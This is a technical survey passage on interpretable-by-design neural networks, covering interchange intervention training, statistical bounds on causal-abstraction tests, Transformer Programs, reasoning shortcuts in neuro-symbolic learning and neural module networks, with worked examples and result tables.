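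Strict training can also be hard to complete. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs and kept only the 8 cases that passed their check on the result. They added these to the existing models to train a separate network to predict which connections belong to a circuit. In half of 16 unseen cases, this network would rank a random connection in the circuit above a random connection outside it at least about 95% of the time. *CAuSE* (2025) generates explanations of classifiers that combine several kinds of input. Its version of the interchange loss compares two models' full output probabilities after a swap, not just their answers.

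### Choosing the causal model

Training a network to match a causal model requires knowing a suitable model before training starts. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, contrasts this with a system that intervenes on its own components and learns to predict the effects without being given a causal model. In a network built with known structure, the system found redundant components but did not reliably find components that work only in combination.

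For ReaSCAN, the causal model was a complete program for the task, so an engineer who only wanted correct answers could have run it instead. MNIST-PVR is a more promising case because the program handles the pointing while the network learns to recognise the digits. The method can also use partial knowledge, as with the single variable in MQNLI. But a researcher still has to know what the answer should be when that variable changes, which is much harder for open-ended writing than for arithmetic.

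Several causal models can give the same answers, and a network trained in the ordinary way may not fully match any of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, without interchange training, to add three numbers x, y and z perfectly. The numbers were still separate in the first four layers, and the model had added all three by layer 11. In the layers between, a causal model that adds x + y first matched the network better than those that start with another pair, but none matched fully. They got a better description by letting the causal model differ between inputs. Interchange training could make the network compute x + y first, but this wouldn't show that the order was the best one, because the researcher would have chosen it.

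The researcher also has to choose where in the network to put each variable. In MNIST-PVR, assigning the digits to layers near the output didn't work, and in MQNLI the early layers gave worse results. Geiger and colleagues report that the choice also made a substantial difference in ReaSCAN. Once training succeeds, the variable is in the same place whatever the seed, so a researcher doesn't have to map each network again, unlike with networks trained to have short connections.

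### What a high score leaves open

Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has computed S by the time it reaches A. The activations could hold x and y separately, and a later layer could add them. Swapping A would then carry over 4 and 5, and the network would correctly output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In Pîslar and colleagues' study, a causal model in which one variable holds the sum of all three numbers matched every layer of GPT-2 perfectly, including the early ones that had added nothing, because the swapped part of the network was large enough to carry all three numbers. Interchange training is still more demanding than training on logical rules, because each swap ties the activations to the variable's value on a particular input. A network can satisfy logical rules while giving its concepts the wrong meanings. To show that A holds only the sum, a researcher would need a further test,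 such as checking that inputs with the same x + y produce the same activations.

Researchers can rarely test every swap. With three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and tasks with text have far more. As Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, point out, high accuracy on the tested pairs supports a match but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. Statistics can at least limit the error from sampling. If a researcher decides in advance to test n randomly chosen swaps, a standard bound gives the margin of error:

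margin = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true accuracy lies outside the margin. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of one point requires about 18,400.

This bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often someone checks. Researchers can also test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results to estimate accuracy on the original mix of swaps. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one. In one case, it needed 64 tests instead of 1,141 to certify that a compressed digit classifier agreed with the original at least 90% of the time.

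But the guarantee covers only the kind of swap tested. That compressed classifier kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. It agreed with the original 99% of the time when each test swapped about a tenth of these neurons, but 69% of the time when each test swapped about half. Asiaee also stresses that a precise estimate doesn't show that the causal model is the right one. A useful test of a network trained on swaps would include kinds of swap that training didn't use.

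### Maps that can match anything

Interchange training usually assigns variables to particular neurons. In a network trained without it, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers look for an alignment map. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the procedure. A reversible function converts the activations into new numbers, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse function converts the result back into activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network unchanged and learns a rotation that makes the effects of the swaps match the causal model.

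A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. The map can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer, so in effect the map does the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

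This can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on picking out the right name in a sentence. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The researchers measured accuracy on new examples, so testing on held-out swaps didn't expose the problem. Pruning similarly found a circuit for a nonsensical task in a sparse model. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map. On a smaller task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to a map that wasn't powerful enough.

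For the largest language model, linear maps did distinguish the trained model from the random one. Their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues cite more evidence of non-linear representations and argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers can test a match by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that map is equally accurate, the original match is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

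This objection is weaker against interchange training with fixed neurons, because the network's own weights, rather than a separate map, have to produce the right answer after each swap. The objection applies again if an auditor who doesn't know the original assignment uses a flexible map to search for one, since the search could find a convincing match to an algorithm that the network was never trained to use.

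## Transformers trained to convert into programs

Interchange intervention training needs a researcher to write a causal model before training starts. Another approach fixes only the kinds of operation a transformer may use, and training finds the program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, did the reverse by training a restricted transformer on examples, then converting it automatically into Python. They call such a model a Transformer Program.

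### Slots, rules and lookup tables

In a Transformer Program, the residual stream consists of separate slots, each holding one named variable. The first two hold the token and its position. Each attention head or MLP writes its output to a new slot instead of adding it to existing values. Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of a fixed set of values.

Each attention head has to learn which variables to use as its query, key and value, and a rule that pairs each query value with one key value. At each position, the head selects the nearest position whose key matches and copies the value from there. If nothing matches, it selects the marker at the start of the sequence. Copying from one position keeps the output a single category, whereas an ordinary head would copy a weighted mix from many positions. A second type of head adds up values from all the matching positions, which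 lets it count them.

Each MLP reads only two variables, so the conversion can list the MLP's output for every possible pair of values. With eight values per variable, the list has 64 entries. The last step is less like a program, because a classifier adds up a learned score from every variable for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A choice between, say, the token and the position as a head's query has no useful gradient, so during training the model uses a weighted mix of the options, known as a continuous relaxation:

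weight of option i = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all options j of exp((zⱼ + gⱼ) ÷ τ)

Here z is the option's learned score, g is random noise that makes training try different options, and τ is the temperature. Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. At 0.01, the first option has practically all the weight. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training. The conversion then keeps the most probable option for each choice and writes the rules as Python "if" statements. The resulting program gives the same outputs as the network with those choices fixed.

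### One learned program, step by step

In the simplest task, the model reads alternating letters and numbers, ending with a letter. If that letter has appeared before, the answer is the number that followed it. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". For the input a1b2b2a, the answer is 1.

The learned program has two attention heads. The first has a rule for each position, such as "at position 2, copy the token from position 1" and "at position 3, copy the token from position 2". The second has a rule for each letter, such as "if the current token is a, find a position where the first head's output is a, and copy the token from there". The heads produce these values:

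| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Second head's output | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

The program answers the final "a" as follows:

1. The first head has already copied each token one place to the right, so its output at position 2 is "a".
2. At position 7, the current token is "a", so the second head searches the earlier positions for an "a" in the first head's output. Only position 2 matches.
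3. The second head copies the token at position 2, which is 1.
4. The classifier gives the highest score to the answer 1.

If the last letter were "c", nothing would match, so the second head would copy the start marker. The classifier can learn to output "unknown" for that marker.

The program was right on every test example, but one of its rules looks like a bug. At position 9, the first head copies from position 0 instead of position 8. This causes no errors, because position 9 is the last and the right answer there doesn't depend on the token just before it. The program also has no rule for position 10, so it can't handle a longer sequence, even though the idea behind it would work at any length.

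### Accuracy on algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven small algorithmic tasks and measured the share of output tokens that were correct. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated these tasks with more model sizes, added two new tasks, and also measured the share of answers that were entirely correct. Both teams report results for their best models, as percentages.

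| Task | Tokens correct (Friedman and colleagues) | Tokens correct (Lee and colleagues) | Whole answers correct (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Count tokens that are equally common | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
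| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.1 | 2.7 |
| Add two numbers, with position hints | – | 91.5 | 39.7 |

The last column is the better measure of whether a program works, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. By that measure, the best addition program almost always failed. Lee and colleagues raised its score to 76.3% with a larger model and better-balanced training examples, but the improved program still gave 31 instead of 41 for 19 + 22.

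Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks. When they doubled both the maximum sequence length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16 tokens, both kinds of model got worse, but Transformer Programs declined much more. In the hardest setting, they were over 50 percentage points behind. These were new models trained on the longer sequences, so the results don't show how a program would do on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

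### Where the search for a program fails

Many of these failures occur because training misses solutions that the architecture can represent. For example, a Transformer Program can reverse a sequence using two layers with one attention head each. The first head finds the end of the sequence, an MLP computes the position to copy from, and the second head copies the token. With sequences of up to 16 tokens, training did not find this solution, and models of the right size got about 24% of tokens correct.

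Friedman and colleagues then set some of the choices by hand and learned the rest by training. When they set the rules and input variables of both heads and the input variables of the MLP, accuracy over three seeds was 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. Accuracy was about 95% when they left only the last of these, the MLP's input variables, to training. It was between 14% and 44% when they left the first head's input variables, the second head's input variables or the second head's rule to training. One wrong choice of this kind can make the other parts useless, so improving those parts gives gradient descent little signal.

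Fixing each of a model's choices to a single option can also destroy the solution it learned while it could mix options, and the conversion to Python is exact only after the choices are fixed. Partway through training, when it could still mix options, one of Lee and colleagues' addition models got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2% right. By the end of training, the model got 56.1% right.

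Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve the search by changing how the options compete:

weights = (1 − α) × softmax + α × sparsemax

Softmax is the formula given earlier, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls. Sparsemax can give an option a weight of exactly zero. At a temperature of 1, it turns scores of 2 and 1 into weights of 100% and 0%, whereas softmax gives 73% and 27%. Lai-Dang and colleagues also let heads blend their matching rules with graded scores when the right match is uncertain, and added position information to numerical variables.

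With all three changes, token accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% on ranking by frequency, and from 66.8% to 91.8% on counting equally common tokens. But Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.4% on the counting task, so that gain comes from a weak baseline. Used alone, the new way of choosing options shortened the program but lowered accuracy on the ranking task to 73.6%. With 16 tokens and 16 possible values, the full method reached 87.6% on sorting but only 59.4% on reversing.

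Lee and colleagues reimplemented the three changes, and their version made ranking worse. Average token accuracy over five seeds was 65.0%, compared with 81.8% for the original method. Their implementation may differ from Lai-Dang and colleagues', but the improvement is evidently not easy to reproduce.

### Separating movement from calculation

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer. It stores ordinary numbers in its slots instead of categories, so it can work with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Each attention head only selects a position and copies a number from it unchanged. Small MLPs and a final weighted sum do all the calculation. The MLPs usually combine two numbers from the same position into one.

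Training uses the same shift from softmax to sparsemax as Lai-Dang and colleagues' method, with a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss fell slightly before the models' choices became discrete, so the models learned to do the tasks while still mixing options.

Unlike the conversion of a Transformer Program, this conversion to code has to infer what each part of the network does. For each attention head, it tests whether the head copies from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each MLP, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them (symbolic regression). It then works backwards from the final sum, drops variables with tiny weights, and assembles the rest into a program. Because the formulas are fitted, the program approximates the network and is not guaranteed to be equivalent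 to it.

One model learned to report whether exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1. If x is the current digit and p the previous one, the extracted program computes:

v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

Few readers would recognise the task from this formula, but up to rounding it simplifies to x + p − 2xp, which is 0 if the digits match and 1 if they differ. Here the readable version comes from algebra done after the conversion.

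Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks, mostly from an earlier study that had extracted programs from recurrent networks. The extracted programs were always right on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for the earlier method. The worst result was 2% accuracy, on a simulation of magnetic motion. On the five tasks with continuous quantities, which the earlier method can't handle, the errors were small. The study didn't compare the Discrete Transformer with ordinary transformers. It also left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, which makes the results look more general than they are.

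Nearly all these tasks used sequences of ten numbers, and some of the programs depend on this. To compute a running total, the model reads ten numbers and then writes ten totals. The extracted program adds the latest total to the number nine positions back, which is the next number to add. With 12 numbers, it would add the one two places past the correct number. The code is short, readable and correct on every test example, but it gives wrong totals for sequences of any other length.

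### Different seeds, different programs

Training with a different random seed doesn't reliably produce the same program, or one that works as well. Lai-Dang and colleagues report that different seeds can lead to programs of different length and structure for the same task. Friedman and colleagues trained five seeds for each algorithmic task and reported only the model that did best on a separate set of examples, so their results don't show how often the method performs that well.

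Lee and colleagues trained five models to count equally common tokens, using an improved set of examples. While the models could still mix options, each at some point got more than 99.8% of whole answers right, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. On sorting, about 30 attempts at retraining produced only one model that was right on all 19,530 possible inputs.

The Discrete Transformer was more consistent. On three tasks, every model large enough for the task yielded a working program from all three seeds. But working programs for the same task can use different algorithms. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from a model that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to select the larger number with attention instead of calculating it. Larger models also yielded programs with more duplicate steps. A model that adds the last two numbers yielded 78 lines of code,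 and a penalty on the weights in the final sum reduced this to 22.

### What a readable program makes possible

A Transformer Program's code describes everything the discrete network does, so researchers don't have to search for circuits as they do in a weight-sparse transformer. They can pause the code at any line, inspect every variable, and use standard tools to remove code that never runs. Friedman and colleagues used a simple clean-up to shorten one bracket-checking program from 9,975 lines to 892.

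Lee and colleagues show how this helps explain errors. One of their programs counts how often each token occurs, and it got every test example right. An automated logic solver then found that it fails on seven copies of the number 4, for which it outputs six. The code shows that an attention head counts seven, but the classifier has no "7" label because no training example needed one. The team added examples with higher counts and retrained the model from five seeds. All five new models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens.

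This check doesn't require reading the code, since a researcher could also run an ordinary network on every possible input. Discrete operations do make it easier to translate a model into logic for a solver, but the solver's running time rises quickly with sequence length. For another task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check sequences of seven tokens, including the start marker. It had not finished checking sequences of eight tokens after eight hours, so the team ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead.

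Longer programs are much harder to understand. Two of Lee and colleagues' programs for ranking tokens by frequency each had over 2,000 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs. On one input, one of these programs wrongly ranked 4 second instead of 3. The team traced the error to a head that had correctly counted four 4s. The classifier used this count to subtract 8.6 from the score for 3 but only 1.4 from the score for 4, which gave 4 the highest score. The team could explain this error but could not recover the whole ranking method. Every line of the program is readable, but its answer depends on a sum of dozens of learned scores that have no obvious meaning.

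Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their programs can be complicated and unintuitive. A sorting program of about 300 lines contained no familiar sorting method. One of its attention heads looks for a 1 for early positions in the output and a 4 for later ones, then makes those answers more likely. The researchers suggest reading such a program as a collection of small rules instead of a single algorithm.

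### Beyond small algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs to label names in news reports and to classify short texts. The table's simple baselines process each word separately and ignore word order. The first row gives F1 scores, and the others give accuracy in percent.

| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label people, places and organisations | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
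| Classify questions by type | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Tell opinion from fact | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Classify news by topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The Transformer Programs did about as well as small ordinary transformers, but three of these tasks require little more than counting words. The name-labelling task is better evidence that the method can use context. The program for this task assigns each word to several learned groups, one of which contains "at", "In" and "Saturday". If the previous word is in this group, the program is more likely to label the current word as a place.

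Lai-Dang and colleagues got similar accuracy on these tasks, usually with shorter programs. They reduced the program for classifying questions from 5,520 lines to 827, although their measure counts only active rules and operations.

All of these tasks have a small set of possible labels and use short texts with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. None of the studies trained a model to write text, and Lai-Dang and colleagues say their method lacks the mechanisms needed for translation or summarising. The Discrete Transformer has been tried only on sequences of numbers. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may need more layers for longer sequences, because each head can copy only one value at a time.

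## Logical rules in training, and concepts that take the wrong meaning

In a Transformer Program, training finds the program, which can be too long for anyone to follow. Neuro-symbolic methods instead start with rules that a person has written, such as "the answer is the sum of the two digits". A neural network then learns to recognise the concepts in the rules, such as the digit in each image. Researchers usually give the network the right answers but no labels for the concepts, and hope that the rules will make each concept mean what its name suggests.

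### From a rule to a loss

A rule either holds or fails, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses the probability that the rule holds. The network gives each concept a probability of being true, and the loss treats the concepts as independent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give a formula that amounts to:

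semantic loss = −log(total probability of all combinations that satisfy the rule)

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three concepts is true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

only the first is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
only the second is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
only the third is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The rule holds with probability 0.582, so the loss is −log 0.582 = 0.54. If training moves the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the rule holds with probability 0.906 and the loss falls to 0.10.

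The loss would be just as low if the network assigned an equally high probability to the second or third concept instead. From the starting values above, reducing the loss raises the first probability and lowers the other two, so the concept that was already most probable becomes more so. If the second concept is the true one, the semantic loss makes the error worse, and something else in training has to correct it.

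Rules of the form "if A, then B" have a further weakness, because they hold whenever A is false. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks on handwritten digits with no labels for the 6s, and instead supplied the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6". A network trained with the semantic loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it never broke the rule, but it recognised none of the 6s.

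Takemura and Inoue's own method encodes the rules as a matrix, which links each broken rule directly to the network outputs responsible. It recognised 92.3% of the 6s, but only 42.4% in a second collection of digits. They attribute much of the method's success to the direct link. But NeurASP, an earlier system with a similar link, recognised no 6s, and they acknowledge that the link isn't enough by itself.

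### Predicting through the rules

The semantic loss acts only during training, so the finished network can still give an answer that breaks the rules. DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues also introduced in 2018, uses the rules to make its predictions as well. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe how it works. For digit sums, the calculation is:

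probability of a sum = total probability of all digit pairs with that sum

Suppose the network assigns probability 0.8 to the first image being a 3 and 0.2 to it being a 1. For the second image, it assigns 0.9 to a 2 and 0.1 to a 4. The pairs (3, 2) and (1, 4) both add up to 5, so the probability of 5 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Training raises the probability of the correct sum.

Because every prediction goes through the rules, an answer that contradicts them has zero probability. Applying the rules takes more computation, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have over two million combinations. DeepProbLog makes the calculation practical by first compiling the rules into a more compact form.

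The guarantee doesn't cover the concepts themselves. In the example, (3, 2) and (1, 4) both give the right answer, and the training label doesn't show which pair is in the images.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could always read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. But for 4 + 2 it would add 3 and 4 and answer 7.

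A reasoning shortcut is a solution that satisfies the given rules and labels but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts. Its training loss is as low as the correct solution's, so training for longer on the same examples does not push the network toward the correct one.

If the network reads each image separately, 60 ways of reading these four digits fit the two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the 4 as any of the ten digits, which fixes its reading of the 5, and the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which fixes its reading of the 2. Adding a third example, 4 + 2 = 6, leaves six ways. In one of these, the network reads 4 and 3 as one too high, and 5 and 2 as one too low. Every training sum adds a digit read too high to one read too low, so the errors cancel.

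A change like this, which alters the concepts but leaves every training answer the same, is a symmetry. Adding the example 4 + 3 = 7 breaks the symmetry and leaves only the correct reading, because both digits are in the same group and their errors no longer cancel.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies which sets of rules have such symmetries. In one example, four network outputs must stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, with each number used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, because the two numbers in each pair can swap and the two pairs can trade places. Fixing the meaning of one output leaves two assignments.

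In another example, each of three outputs must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. Checking only swaps would therefore miss some shortcuts.

Driving rules can be symmetrical too. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of reasoning shortcuts, describes a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Both concepts lead to the same action, so the network's "red light" concept could also respond to pedestrians without causing any wrong stops.

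The error matters if engineers reuse the concepts with different rules, for example in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to pass a red light when the road is clear of pedestrians. It also makes explanations wrong, because the system would report that it stopped for a red light when there was only a pedestrian. It weakens formal verification too, because a proof that the car stops for pedestrians only shows that it stops when the concept named "pedestrian" is active, and something else may activate that concept.

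### How often networks take shortcuts

Complete training data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, consider a network that reads three bits and reports whether the number of ones is odd. Each answer is correct for four of the eight possible inputs. Even if training covers all eight, the network can represent each input as any of the four that share its answer. As a result, 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings get a perfect training score, but only one represents every input correctly.

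They also consider training that requires the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the input. This prevents two inputs from sharing a representation, but 4! × 4! = 576 mappings remain. By their formula, ruling out all the wrong mappings would require concept labels for three of the four inputs in each group.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues measured how often networks learn shortcuts in practice. They tested three methods: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which score rules by degrees of truth. For each method, they trained networks until 30 had near-perfect scores. On the three-bit task, all of these networks had learned a shortcut. On a digit-addition task whose training data covered every pair of digits, 97% had learned one with DeepProbLog, 83% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

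The shortcuts disappeared from both tasks when the researchers made the model predict each concept independently of the others. For digits, this means that one network reads each image separately, so it can't adjust its reading of the first digit to suit the second.

This fix fails when the training data has gaps. In MNIST-EvenOdd, networks learn from only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Networks that read each image separately had F1 scores between 85% and 99% on the sums, but no more than 0.3% on the digits.

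### What the remedies require

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training examples, the loss and the architecture. Each remedy changes at least one of these. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies, including their own prototype-based one, on MNIST-EvenOdd. The last three columns give F1 scores for the digits, in percent.

| Remedy | What it requires | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
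|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruct the images | A second network | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward equal use of all digits | Digits that are about equally common | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Label two digits | Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Equal use and two labelled digits | Both of the above | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | All of the above | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes | One labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

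Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results show that two of the three older remedies are enough to match prototypes for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, although they write that all three are needed. Prototypes still have the advantage that they need far fewer labels and also work with the semantic loss.

A prototype is the average position of a concept's labelled images in the space of the network's activations. The network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

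probability of a concept = exp(−squared distance to its prototype) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all competing concepts

If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Training on the rules still changes the network, but each image's gradient now depends on these distances as well as the rules. This favours readings in which an image belongs with the labelled examples it resembles.

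Some of the gain comes from the labels themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained DeepProbLog's network on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies, without prototypes, and its score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 55%. On Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes, the score was 25% without labels, 91% with pretraining and 94% with prototypes. The method is also sensitive to missing labels. Its Kand-Logic score fell to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two concepts had none.

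Prototypes helped much less with real photographs. In BDD-OIA, a system uses 21 concepts to decide how a car should respond to a dashcam image. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images, which raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 8% to 16%. The scores had standard deviations of 13 to 15 points, so this gain is uncertain. Their theory assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is probably less realistic for road scenes than for digits.

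Marconato, Vergari and colleagues started from a higher score on the same task, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. When they added concept labels to DeepProbLog's training, its concept score rose from 39.4% to 60.5%, but its score for choosing the right driving actions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

A second task can sometimes take the place of concept labels. The same researchers trained networks on the sums of a few digit pairs, on their products, or on both. Concept scores were about 0% with sums alone, between 38% and 78% with products alone, and at least 98% with both. A sum and a product together determine two numbers, apart from their order. But this method requires correct answers for a second task that uses the same concepts.

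More training examples can also break symmetries. Takemura and Inoue began with 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two still hold if the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Their matrix method and NeurASP both read 41.1% of the digits correctly, about the score of a network that recognised only 0 and 1. With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 added, both methods exceeded 99%.

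Removing the ambiguity isn't always enough. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only one possible reading of the digits, but the matrix method reached just 68.3% when that was the only sum added. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% however many sums the researchers added. A reasoning shortcut can't explain that score, because any reading that fits the sums gets 0 and 1 right, so something else must have gone wrong in DeepProbLog's training or evaluation.

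The published rules also reveal more about the images than the sums do. For example, the rule for a total of 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, which is almost a label for each image.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino use a program to look for ambiguity before training. It takes the rules and the intended meaning of each output, then searches for other assignments of meanings that satisfy the rules. If it finds one, it fixes the meaning of one output and searches again. For MNIST-EvenOdd, it found 35 shortcuts and removed them by fixing the meanings of two outputs.

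For BDD-OIA, it reached its search limit of 10,000 shortcuts and had to fix all 21 concepts. On a related driving task, it couldn't remove the shortcuts within 100 rounds. The driving searches used only a few artificial examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

Each search took less than a second, but the researchers prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every large set of rules. Fixing a concept's meaning is also easier in the search program than in a network, which usually needs labelled examples. Labelling 21 concepts is already laborious, and a language model could need labels for far more.

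### Modules that do each other's jobs

Concepts can also take the wrong meaning when a person specifies the steps of a computation. A neural module network turns a sentence into a program whose steps are small learned networks, or modules. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

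The designer names the modules, but training may score only the final answer. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) shows a network that correctly answered "false" even though its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. The module had merged finding with filtering. Someone reading the program would misunderstand how the network reached its answer, and if the answer had been wrong, they would have had trouble telling which module caused the error.

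To measure this, the researchers collected the correct output of each module for 536 examples from NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two images. They did the same for 215 examples from DROP, where the task is to answer questions about passages of text. They gave the networks correct programs during these tests so that errors in writing the programs wouldn't affect the scores.

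For images, they compared the boxes that a module selected with boxes that people had drawn, and calculated F1. If "find" selects one of two dogs and nothing else, everything it selects is correct but it has found only half the dogs, so its F1 is 67%. For text, each module spreads its probability over the words of the passage, and the score is:

score = −sum over correct phrases of log(probability the module gives to that phrase)

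A lower score is better. If there is one correct phrase, a module that gives it a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 2.30. On both datasets, training on final answers did not make the modules perform their named jobs, even for images, where training also used correct programs.

One cause of wrong meanings is a module with too much freedom. If "count" has access to the picture's visual features, it can do some of the finding and filtering itself, and the earlier modules get little useful feedback. A simpler "count" only adds up the probabilities from the module before it. This gives the earlier modules clear feedback, but it can count the same dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. A third design has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to visual features, and it learns to ignore overlapping and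 unlikely boxes.

A missing module causes a similar problem. Suppose a question asks for the longest touchdown in a football report, but the program has no step for choosing the largest number. The "find" module must then pick out the longest touchdown itself, instead of finding all the touchdowns.

The most direct fix is to supervise the modules' outputs. Before training on NLVR2, the researchers trained "find" and "filter" on another set of questions about images in which people had already marked the objects. They added a loss that rewarded high probabilities for the correct boxes and low probabilities for the others. For text, they used simple heuristics to supply the correct outputs for the modules that find numbers and dates.

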